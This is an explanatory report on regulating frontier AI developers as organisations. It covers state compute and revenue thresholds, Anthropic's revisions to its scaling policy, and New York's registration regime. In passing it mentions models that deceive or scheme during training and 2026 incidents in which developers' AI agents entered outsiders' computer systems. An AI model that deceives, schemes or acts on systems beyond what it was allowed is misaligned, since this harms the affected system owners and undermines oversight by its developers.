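# Regulating the internal organisation of AI developers: registration, required governance structures and safety teams

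## Why a state might regulate the developer as an organisation

A small number of companies develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They train the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which few other firms can afford to do. Lawmakers call the most powerful of these systems frontier models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about the firms that build them. Lawmakers were worried about catastrophic risk, which the three states define roughly as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model might help somebody make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or it might act against its developers' wishes.

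A state that regulates the developer as an organisation writes rules about the company itself. These rules cover whether it must register with the authorities, who inside it is responsible for safety, whether anyone there can object to a launch, and who checks it from outside. American banks and insurers have long worked under such rules. The idea is newer in AI, where it competes with two others.

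### Models, uses and companies

A model-based rule applies because of some property of the model. The standard example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing. It would have required their developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care against mass casualties or very large damage. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

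A use-based rule applies because of what someone does with AI. One example is HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to loans, insurance, jobs and much else. It defined a decision so broadly that an employer who posted a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment for the platform's algorithm.

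An entity-based rule applies to a company because of characteristics of the company itself. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, remains the main statement of the case for such rules. Its sample rule would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Ball joined the White House science and technology office shortly after writing the paper.

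Which companies a law covers is a separate question from what it requires of them, so a statute can select companies by the models they have trained and still regulate their conduct as a whole. The three state laws take a mixed approach, placing their heaviest duties on firms that have both trained a frontier model and earned a large revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard such a mixture as a reasonable intermediate step, though it retains some of the problems of counting computing power.

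### The case for looking at the company

One argument for regulating the developer starts from the limits of using training compute to decide which models to regulate. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers when it used more computing power at the moment of answering. The amount of computing used in training was therefore a weaker guide to what the model could do. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below SB 1047's training-compute threshold. Training compute is also hard to measure, because it is unclear whether to count computing lost when a run crashes and restarts, or computing used to produce artificial training data.

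Instead of using the proxy, a legislator could name the dangerous property directly, such as a strong tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would work less well, because researchers do not agree on how to measure such properties, and a company that would come under the law by discovering one would have a good reason not to look for them.

Rules on uses, by contrast, apply too late, after the model has been trained. If a model learns to deceive during training, its users can do little about it, and they may well be the people it deceives. Legislators would also have to predict which uses will be dangerous, although nobody can list all the uses of the technology.

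The most important argument for organisational rules is that some risks lie in the company rather than in any particular model. A developer may guard an algorithmic secret, meaning an unpublished method for building stronger models, so carelessly that a foreign state steals it and trains powerful models of its own. It may fail to vet a recruit who then sabotages its safety-critical systems. It may quietly abolish an internal safeguard against such theft or sabotage. Or it may use a powerful model internally, for instance to trade on the financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the staff, software and other models around it. Rules about models would not address the theft, the sabotage or the loss of the safeguard, and would address only part of the risk from the trading.

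Two models that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. A regulator who examined each model separately could pass both. Whether the models are ever used together depends on how the developer runs its organisation.

Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, and there are few of them (five to ten in the United States, on Ball and Ramakrishnan's count), so a generalist legislator has some chance of keeping up. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers look more like banks than drug makers, because they alter and recombine their systems all the time. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, and American law deals with drugs product by product.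 But a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, and much of banking law deals with the bank itself. Regulating the company also means that officials need not define a "new" model before asking for a disclosure. The company reports at fixed intervals on what it has found in all its systems, and also when it makes a major decision in between.

The strongest part of this argument is its criticism of training compute as a measure. The claim about speed is a plausible prediction, but the paper offers no measurements to support it. The argument as a whole supports looking at the company, but it does not show that any particular officer, committee or team makes a company safer, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that it does. They mention possible requirements ranging from disclosure alone to oversight like that of nuclear power plants, with a chief risk officer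 who reports to the board in between, and they endorse none of them.

They also acknowledge that a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be easy to spot.

The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread. If a model well behind the frontier could help a wide range of people make a biological weapon, a law that covers only the biggest spenders would miss most of the places where a disaster could begin. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, but reply that entity-based rules would still be necessary. The leading firms would go on producing risks that are new in kind, such as agents that scheme during training, or worse in degree, and somebody has to study those risks as they appear. They admit that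 they have no very good answer for everything behind the frontier. They would spend heavily on hardening critical infrastructure, and they doubt that limits on who may possess a model would work without close cooperation between states. Their reply is sound, but it limits the case for entity-based rules to dangers that begin in the leading companies. Other measures would also be needed if dangerous models became cheap and widely held.

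### Why developers' own promises have not settled the matter

A company can appoint a risk officer and open a reporting line without any law. Anthropic did so early. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document on how it would handle catastrophic risk. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. The policy's core was a promise that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would either have matching safeguards in place or pause development and deployment.

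Anthropic loosened the promise in stages. The first version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024 the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026) also records smaller changes. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, having overrun the old limit by three days, and explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. In May 2025, the month in which it switched on its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said the threats it was considering at that level did not depend on such people. Ball and Ramakrishnan include insider sabotage in their list of company-level risks.

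Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed substantially in its third version, on 24 February 2026. It now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model became a recommendation. Anthropic also dropped its general promise to pause and now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations: while it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk and it has yet to match them. It did not lower the protections already in force, and it added disclosure duties, including a risk report every three to six months that also covers some models used only inside the company.

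Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had been hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it ended. Political priorities had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one firm to build, and the highest security standard in a RAND report would probably require help from national security agencies. Above all, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, careless developers will set the pace of development.

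Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's policy change but came to approve of it with reservations. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment the company would not keep. The old policy also gave the company a motive to deny that a model had reached a threshold that triggered burdensome requirements. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other developers will use it as an excuse. Much of the new disclosure still depends on what the company reports about itself.

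Anthropic's retreat is the best documented because Anthropic publishes its revisions. In August 2026, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accused all three leading developers of walking back or working around their own safety commitments over the previous two years, with no external standard to stop them.

The question became more urgent in 2026, when AI agents under their own developers' control got into outsiders' computer systems. According to a critic's list reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration, not a misaligned goal, explained the cases involving Claude, and later walked the letter back. If misconfiguration was the cause, the fault lay in how the company set up and supervised its own work, which a rule about customers' uses would not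 cover.

None of this proves bad faith. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same critic with a list of decisions the company had made to its own disadvantage, including delaying a model called Mythos. On 30 November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. This came nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. But the pause was voluntary, so Anthropic can end it, and its competitors are not obliged to pause at all.

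The developers' best excuse for not being more cautious is therefore also an argument for law. If a firm that acts cautiously alone would fall behind its competitors, a rule that binds every firm at the frontier removes much of that obstacle, at least within one country. Anthropic's policy describes third-party governance of all relevant developers as probably the best way to carry out its recommendations. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the November pause, called for legislation that would include risk assessment, auditing and evaluators who work inside the company, a step that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence also supports.

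A developer can comply with organisational rules and still drop the commitments those rules are meant to support. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and the anonymous reporting line for staff, but it dropped the promise to pause that both were there to help enforce. If a state had required only the officer and the reporting line, Anthropic would have complied throughout.

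### What each instrument is for

Early proposals for organisational rules were modest. Toner and Fist (2023), drawing on a series of expert workshops, judged that governments could already ask for information, for example through a register of large models. They considered licences and compulsory safety practices premature because good practice was still immature and agencies lacked expertise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, emphasised whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and reporting of harmful incidents.

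By 2026, proposals covered more of a company's internal organisation. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a named officer for each developer's safety framework and government examiners to inspect the developer's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Williams and Freund suggest that a developer could commit a minimum amount of staff or money to its safety goals. Many such rules are management-based, meaning the state requires a company to plan for its risks but lets it choose the measures.

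Registration, required governance structures and safety teams serve different purposes, so a law that contains only one of them lacks the benefits of the others. An officer with no staff can do little more than sign documents. A register gives officials a developer's name and address, but no power to refuse anything.

| Instrument | What the state requires | Goal | The failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
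| Registration | The developer tells a public body who it is and keeps the details current | Visibility | Officials first hear of a developer after an accident |
| Licensing | The developer obtains permission, which the authority may refuse, limit or withdraw | Permission | A developer goes ahead however weak its safeguards are |
| Lines of control | Different people run the risky work, challenge it and audit it | Internal challenge | The team that wants to launch a model also decides whether it is safe |
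| Named officers | An identifiable person answers for the company's safety duties | Personal accountability | Everyone took part in the decision and nobody answers for it |
| Safety-team rules | The company gives its safety staff enough people, money and computing power | Capacity | The framework promises tests that nobody has time to run |
| Reporting channels | Staff can raise concerns without reprisal | Early warning | An engineer knows about a danger and keeps quiet |
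| External audit | An outside body with no financial interest in the result checks the company | Verification | The company marks its own work |

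## Which companies the rules cover

California, New York and Illinois use the same two-part test to decide which companies to regulate. First, anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model is a frontier developer, and must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Second, a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and must do much more, including publishing a frontier AI framework. The law firm Latham & Watkins considers the three states' thresholds materially identical, so a developer covered by one of the laws will almost certainly be covered by the others if it develops, deploys or operates its model in those states.

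New York at first chose a different measure, the cost of the computing used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would count yearly spending on AI research. These measures do not all cover the same companies.

### Training compute

The state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The same figure appeared in Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's order on AI, which President Trump rescinded (DLA Piper, 2025), and in SB 1047. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and it places extra duties on the provider. No research shows that models become dangerous at 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

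The EU's guidelines include a method for counting operations from hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. A company running 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 percent of their peak speed would reach 10^26 operations after about 145 days.

The difficulty is deciding which chips to count. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, follows the EU method. During reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards a model for good answers, the developers used 32 extra chips to run a second model that graded the answers, and they counted those chips too. The American definitions contain no comparable formula. However, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires the developer to add the computing power used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning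 or other material modification to that of the original run, and New York and Illinois have the same rule.

This rule matters more than it would have a few years ago. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that about 99 percent of training compute went into the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent and expected the share to rise. Because the state laws count those stages, the legal measure still works as they grow, but developers have more compute to add up and more to dispute. If models go on learning after release, it will be hard to say when training ends.

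Inference, the computing a model uses when it answers, is a bigger problem, as OpenAI's o1 showed. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any obligation to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds two more ways around the threshold. A developer can train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing that went into the original.

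The research group Epoch AI still treats training compute as a helpful proxy for capability, because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. *Beyond Training* would keep the thresholds as a first screen for models that may be highly capable. That seems right, but the state laws also use the thresholds to limit most of a covered developer's duties to its frontier models. The developer need not publish a transparency report for a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. California's whistleblower protections are broader and cover dangers from any of the developer's foundation models, the general-purpose models of which frontier models are the largest.

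### How many models will pass the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025) give the fullest projection, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. When they wrote, in April 2025, Epoch AI estimated that two publicly available models were above 10^26 operations and about 30 were above 10^25. Kumar and Manning expected the total computing available for AI to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40 percent of it would go into training released models at first, and 30 percent from 2027. They divided that amount between large and small models in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

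| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |

The forecast could be too low or too high. The data cover only notable models, so the estimates are probably too low, especially for models far behind the frontier. But the data also include models that developers may never offer in Europe or the United States, and the laws there would not cover those models.

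The intervals are wide, but a fixed threshold clearly becomes outdated quickly. Kumar and Manning cite four- to fivefold annual growth in the size of training runs. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be a tenth of the largest run's size in about a year and a half. They also tested a moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer would have to know the size of its rivals' training runs, which those rivals increasingly keep secret.

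Secrecy also makes the existing thresholds hard to check. To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI began with companies known to own enough hardware, then searched benchmark results for other models that scored at least as well as the lowest-scoring model known to exceed that threshold. A regulator who relied on this method would infer the size of a training run from the model's test scores.

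An increase in the number of frontier models may not bring many more companies under the rules, because one developer can have several models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024 and that frontier systems were increasingly concentrated in a small number of organisations. According to the National Law Review, New York officials have told large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027. The state must publish a list of those that file, so an official count should follow.

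Each state has a procedure for revisiting its definitions. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether a company can tell before training if the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The agencies in New York and Illinois may also propose changes in their annual reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029. None of these agencies can change the threshold, so a legislature would have to act every year or two to keep it near the frontier. The EU's AI Office can raise or lower its own threshold.

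### Revenue

Revenue is a reasonable measure of which companies can afford to comply. Accountants already calculate it, and inflation reduces the real value of a $500 million threshold slowly, so legislators should rarely need to revise the threshold.

The revenue test has little to do with danger, however. It counts revenue from every business in the group. A supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would be a large frontier developer because of its grocery sales, while a laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue would not be one. California's legislators deliberately accepted something like this gap to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They wrote into the act that more legislation may be needed if those companies' models become dangerous.

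The test uses sales from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory whose sales pass $500 million in March 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028. Until then it has the lighter duties, but in California and New York the civil penalties for breaking the transparency rules apply only to large frontier developers.

### Spending on training and research

Computing gets cheaper over time, so a threshold set in operations covers models that are cheaper and cheaper to train. Critics of SB 1047 made this complaint, and legislators responded by adding a second condition, that the computing used in training cost at least $100 million.

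New York first took a similar approach. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), as the governor originally signed it, a frontier model normally had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. A company became a "large developer" once it had trained such a model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. The act counted only the final training run, valued at average American cloud prices on the day the run began. This avoided arguments over what a company with its own data centres pays, but left out failed runs, experiments, data and salaries.

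As computing becomes cheaper, developers can use more of it to train a model before reaching a cost threshold. The 145-day run described earlier uses about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour it costs $139 million, which is above the threshold, but at $1 an hour it costs $69 million and the same model is not covered. Legislators would therefore have to revise the threshold less often, but a lower training cost does not make a model safer. In March 2026 New York replaced its spending test with California's revenue test, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes.

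Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold for research spending counts salaries and experiments as well as training runs. It also applies to companies that plan to spend that much in the current year, so it could cover a company before it has sold anything or finished a large model. They expect the threshold to need revising less often than one based on models, but if research budgets keep growing, a fixed $1 billion will gradually cover companies further from the frontier.

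The weakness is the accounting, because the sample rule depends on the "express or foreseeable aim" of the work, and the same engineers at a large technology company may work on both general-purpose models and ordinary products. A company near the threshold would have some room to describe its research as something else.

### Four invented firms

Suppose four companies face all of these tests. The incumbent sells $80 billion of software and advertising a year and has trained a frontier model. The laboratory has billions of dollars from investors and a frontier model, but hardly any customers. The distiller has trained a small model cheaply on the outputs of a rival's frontier model. The user is a large insurer that rents other companies' models and trains none. The training costs below assume the same $2 per chip-hour.

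| Test | Incumbent | Laboratory | Distiller | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations (frontier developer in the three states) | Caught: 3 × 10^26 | Caught: 2 × 10^26 | Not caught: 5 × 10^24 | Not caught: none |
| More than 10^25 operations (EU presumption) | Caught | Caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Revenue above $500 million, taken alone | Caught: $80 billion | Not caught: $40 million | Not caught: $60 million | Caught: $30 billion |
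| Frontier model and revenue together (large frontier developer) | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| More than $100 million on training compute (New York, first version) | Caught: $417 million | Caught: $278 million | Not caught: $7 million | Not caught: none |
| More than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research | Caught: $6 billion | Caught: $1.5 billion | Not caught: $50 million | Not caught: none |

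Under the current state laws, the laboratory owes only the lighter duties, even though its model may be as dangerous as the incumbent's. Either spending test would treat the two companies alike.

None of the rules cover the distiller, even though New York's first version had a clause that counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its own training cost more than $5 million. An earlier New York State Senate draft had no minimum. The distiller's $7 million model would have qualified, but the company would not, because it had not spent $100 million in total. In practice, the clause would have covered big developers' small distilled models but not those of low-budget imitators. Covering the distiller would require a test of what its model can do. Participants in the workshops that Toner and Fist described considered using benchmark scores for this, alongside compute.

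A company that just uses AI models is covered only if revenue is the sole test, which is a good reason never to use revenue alone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only use, host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York.

The answer is less clear if the insurer fine-tunes another company's frontier model. The original training run counts towards the model's total, but the definitions in California and New York also refer to the computing that "the person has used", which suggests that only the insurer's own computing counts. An amendment in the Illinois General Assembly was meant to settle who counts as the developer of a modified model, but that wording is missing from the definitions in the final text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety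 Measures Act*.

### Splitting a company to avoid the rules

American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers break large payments into smaller ones. Toner and Fist used this example to warn that developers would look for similar ways around compute thresholds. A developer could also try to split itself into smaller companies.

Suppose the incumbent moves its AI work into a new subsidiary with no revenue. The state laws add the revenue of affiliates, meaning any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, even through intermediaries, so the parent's $80 billion still counts. But the acts do not define control. A majority shareholder plainly has it, but a cloud company that owns 30 percent of the laboratory and supplies all its chips is a harder case. If regulators decided that the cloud company had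 control, the laboratory would become a large frontier developer at once.

The affiliate rule combines affiliates' revenue but not their computing. A group might have one subsidiary perform the first 6 × 10^25 operations in training a model and another perform the rest. The model would pass 10^26 operations, but neither subsidiary would have done so alone. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, should cover this arrangement because it defines "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. Illinois uses the same definition. California's act does not define the term.

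The first version of New York's rules transferred the duties to a buyer who acquired all the rights to a finished model, but the amended definition of a developer mentions only whoever trained the model.

Where a statute leaves such gaps, courts and regulators can turn to older doctrines. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several, and their own sample rule would depend on them because it has no affiliate clause. Courts can pierce the corporate veil, which means disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owners because the owners have abused it. Labour law can treat related firms as one employer under its integrated enterprise test, and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Banking regulators use common-control tests, which are the best model for AI because a regulator can apply them in advance and without proving bad faith. Veil piercing usually comes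 after the harm, and courts are reluctant to use it.

None of these doctrines would stop a developer from using technical methods to stay under the compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work *Beyond Training* summarises, identify four such methods, none of which requires creating a subsidiary: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute for inference.

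## Registration and licensing

New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register with the state, whereas California's act has no register. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The final version added the register, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).

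New York's rule looks like something between registration and licensing, because a large developer that has not registered may not operate there at all.

### A New York filing from start to finish

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) applies from 1 January 2027. It bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless the developer has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs.

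If the invented incumbent with $80 billion in revenue had its headquarters in California, it would still have to file in New York, because selling a chatbot to New Yorkers means deploying a frontier model in the state. The laboratory with $40 million in revenue does not file, although it would have to report a serious incident to the same office within 72 hours. The office may therefore not hear of a developer until that developer has an accident, although a register is supposed to identify developers before then.

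The incumbent developer must give its legal identity, every name it trades under, the addresses of its main place of business and each New York office, and three ranked contacts for government inquiries. It must also say who owns it.

A privately held developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, meaning the people or companies who really hold the stake, even if it is registered in another name. It must also name anyone who held that much in the past five years. A publicly traded company names only owners of 50 percent or more, and many such companies have none. A laboratory that listed its shares could therefore go from naming a dozen investors to naming nobody. Federal securities law makes up for part of this loss, because it already requires most people who acquire more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it. The list is useful for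 private laboratories because it would show, for example, a cloud company with a 30 percent stake. Officials could then ask whether that company controls the laboratory and whether its revenue should count towards the $500 million.

The developer renews the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. A private laboratory that raises money often could gain a new 5 percent owner several times in two years, so it may have to file more often. A buyer that has trained no frontier model of its own has no duty to register, so officials may lose track of a model when such a buyer acquires it.

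The public list of developers that have filed omits the details of their contacts. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that produced the final act, exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's freedom of information law. It does not exempt disclosure statements, so a journalist could presumably request the ownership information in them, subject to the usual exceptions, such as those for trade secrets.

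Large frontier developers also pay the whole cost of administering the act. The department divides it among them "pro rata", but the act does not specify whether the shares should depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on the state's plans, puts the budget for carrying out the act at $10.4 million. If ten companies split that sum equally, each would pay $1.04 million. The charge could be lower in later years, since part of the budget is for building computer systems.

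A developer that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, and it still owes its share of the costs. The penalty for a full year without filing is $365,000, or 0.07 percent of $500 million in revenue and less than 0.0005 percent of the incumbent's revenue. A penalty this small is unlikely to change the plans of companies of this size.

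The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation when a large frontier developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document. The National Law Review describes this provision as separate from the daily penalty. A disclosure statement is arguably a document that the developer must transmit, in which case a missing filing could cost much more than $365,000. The daily penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", but the act never defines that term, and a defence lawyer could exploit the gap.

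### The office behind the register

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the register. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. He had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which sells compliance software. WRFA, a local radio station, reported that department staff with technology and cybersecurity experience were already working on the act and that more people would join in the following months. The state had not announced how large the office would be.

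DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. To register, each company must set up access to the portal and confirm that the person filing has authority to act for it. Later guidance from the department gives large frontier developers 30 days from the end of each calendar quarter to submit their summaries of the risks from internal use, unless the office agrees to a different timetable.

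Reports of the launch named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, but did not name any company that had done so. According to The Paypers, a spokesperson said the state could act against companies that fail to register, but would not explain how. A week after the launch, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to lead enforcement of the act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) adds that her office has encouraged AI company employees to submit whistleblower complaints. Such complaints could matter for registration because an employee may be the first to tell the state that an obscure company has trained a frontier model.

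### What officials can do with a register

A register helps officials with mundane tasks. It gives DIGIT three people to call if a model starts attacking hospital computers. The office can also use the list to compare safety frameworks, see which companies have not published one, and send out bills. If a company changes owners, the state should find out within a reasonable time.

Lawyers often mention that registration also helps with service of process, the formal delivery of legal papers to a defendant so that a case can begin. Companies that do business in an American state normally already have to register there and name an agent to accept such papers, so New York's new filing adds little. The three contacts must answer inquiries from government bodies, but the act does not make them agents for lawsuits. The filing would help most with a foreign developer that serves New Yorkers over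 the internet and has never registered as a business in the state, though such a developer may also ignore DIGIT.

Regulators cannot use a register to find companies that fail to register. This hardly matters for now, because officials in Albany already know about companies like OpenAI. It will matter more if the number of frontier models grows as fast as Kumar and Manning forecast and some of them come from little-known firms. DIGIT would then need another source of information, such as chip sales, test results or an insider, to find out who should have filed.

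A New York filing also contains nothing about the models themselves. DIGIT gets that information from other documents, including the frameworks and reports that developers publish and the quarterly summaries they send in confidence. A developer could therefore complete its disclosure statement correctly even if its safeguards were failing.

### Hadfield's case for a national registry

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives the fullest argument for registration. She regards it as infrastructure a state needs before it can write sensible rules. Governments recorded land and surnames to collect taxes, and they now register cars, medical devices, pesticides and offers of shares. These records let the state see what it is dealing with, which she calls "legibility", a term she takes from the political scientist James Scott.

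In her account, advanced AI models are hard for a state to understand for three reasons. They have no fixed purpose, so officials cannot rely on knowing which product a model will end up in. Scientists do not understand well why the models work or what they will be able to do as they grow. Private companies hold most of the existing knowledge and protect it with trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. Researchers can buy a car and crash it, but they cannot afford to build a frontier model and repeat the developer's experiments.

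In July 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large models. A developer that wanted to deploy one in the United States would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing and data it had used in training, how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model had, where the data came from, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and dangers. The developer would not have to pass any test, but it would face penalties for leaving things out or lying.

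They suggested starting just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose that size because the state lacked knowledge of models beyond it, and did not claim that models became dangerous there. This is a better defence of a compute threshold than most, since a register that only collects information does little harm if the threshold is somewhat wrong. The same threshold is much harder to defend when it decides which companies must take expensive precautions.

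Enforcement would rely on customers. A company buying access to a model would have to check that its developer had registered it, perhaps automatically each time the company's software called the model. Employers must already check that a new recruit may legally work, and banks must check that a business exists before they open an account. Developers, including foreign ones that wanted American customers, would then register to avoid losing sales.

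Hadfield's registry would also let the government take models out of use. If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, officials could suspend the registration of similar models, and law-abiding customers would have to stop using them. The registry would then function as a licensing system. Companies would not need approval to enter the market, but officials could revoke their right to stay in it based on their judgment of the risk. That may be a sensible combination, but the registry would need rules on what evidence justifies a suspension and how a developer can appeal, and Hadfield leaves those details open.

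Suspending a model's registration also has practical limits. If only the developer uses a model, there are no customers to check its registration, so suspension would not stop internal deployment. Hadfield raises a related question about businesses that download a model and run it themselves, and suggests the answer should depend on the risk. If thousands of businesses rely on a model, officials will hesitate to suspend it unless the danger is very clear.

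New York adopted only a little of this. Hadfield's remark that the United States has no AI-specific registration regime is now out of date, but New York's filing identifies companies, while the one she proposes would describe models. Customers in New York have no duty to check that a developer has registered. The state's rule does cover development as well as deployment, so a large developer must register even if it is still training a model in the state and has no customers for it.

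### Registers of models and services abroad

The European Union (EU) registers individual models. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of knowing that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the total computing used for training before the main training run, so it can receive the notice before the model exists. By contrast, New York regulators learn of a company only in the year after its sales pass $500 million.

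In the EU, a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It must publish a list of the models with systemic risk. A developer does not have to wait for approval, but the Commission can later ask it to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. Foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU before they put a general-purpose model on the market, with an exception for some open-source models that pose no systemic risk. This requirement addresses the difficulty of serving papers on a distant company more directly than New York's list of contacts does.

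Only one of China's two kinds of filing is close to simple registration. Since March 2022, companies that run recommendation algorithms capable of influencing public opinion have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of starting the service. They submit the provider's name, the algorithm's type and field of use, and a self-assessment report. If the papers are complete, officials issue a number within 30 working days, which the company displays on its website or app. Officials can cancel a filing obtained with false information.

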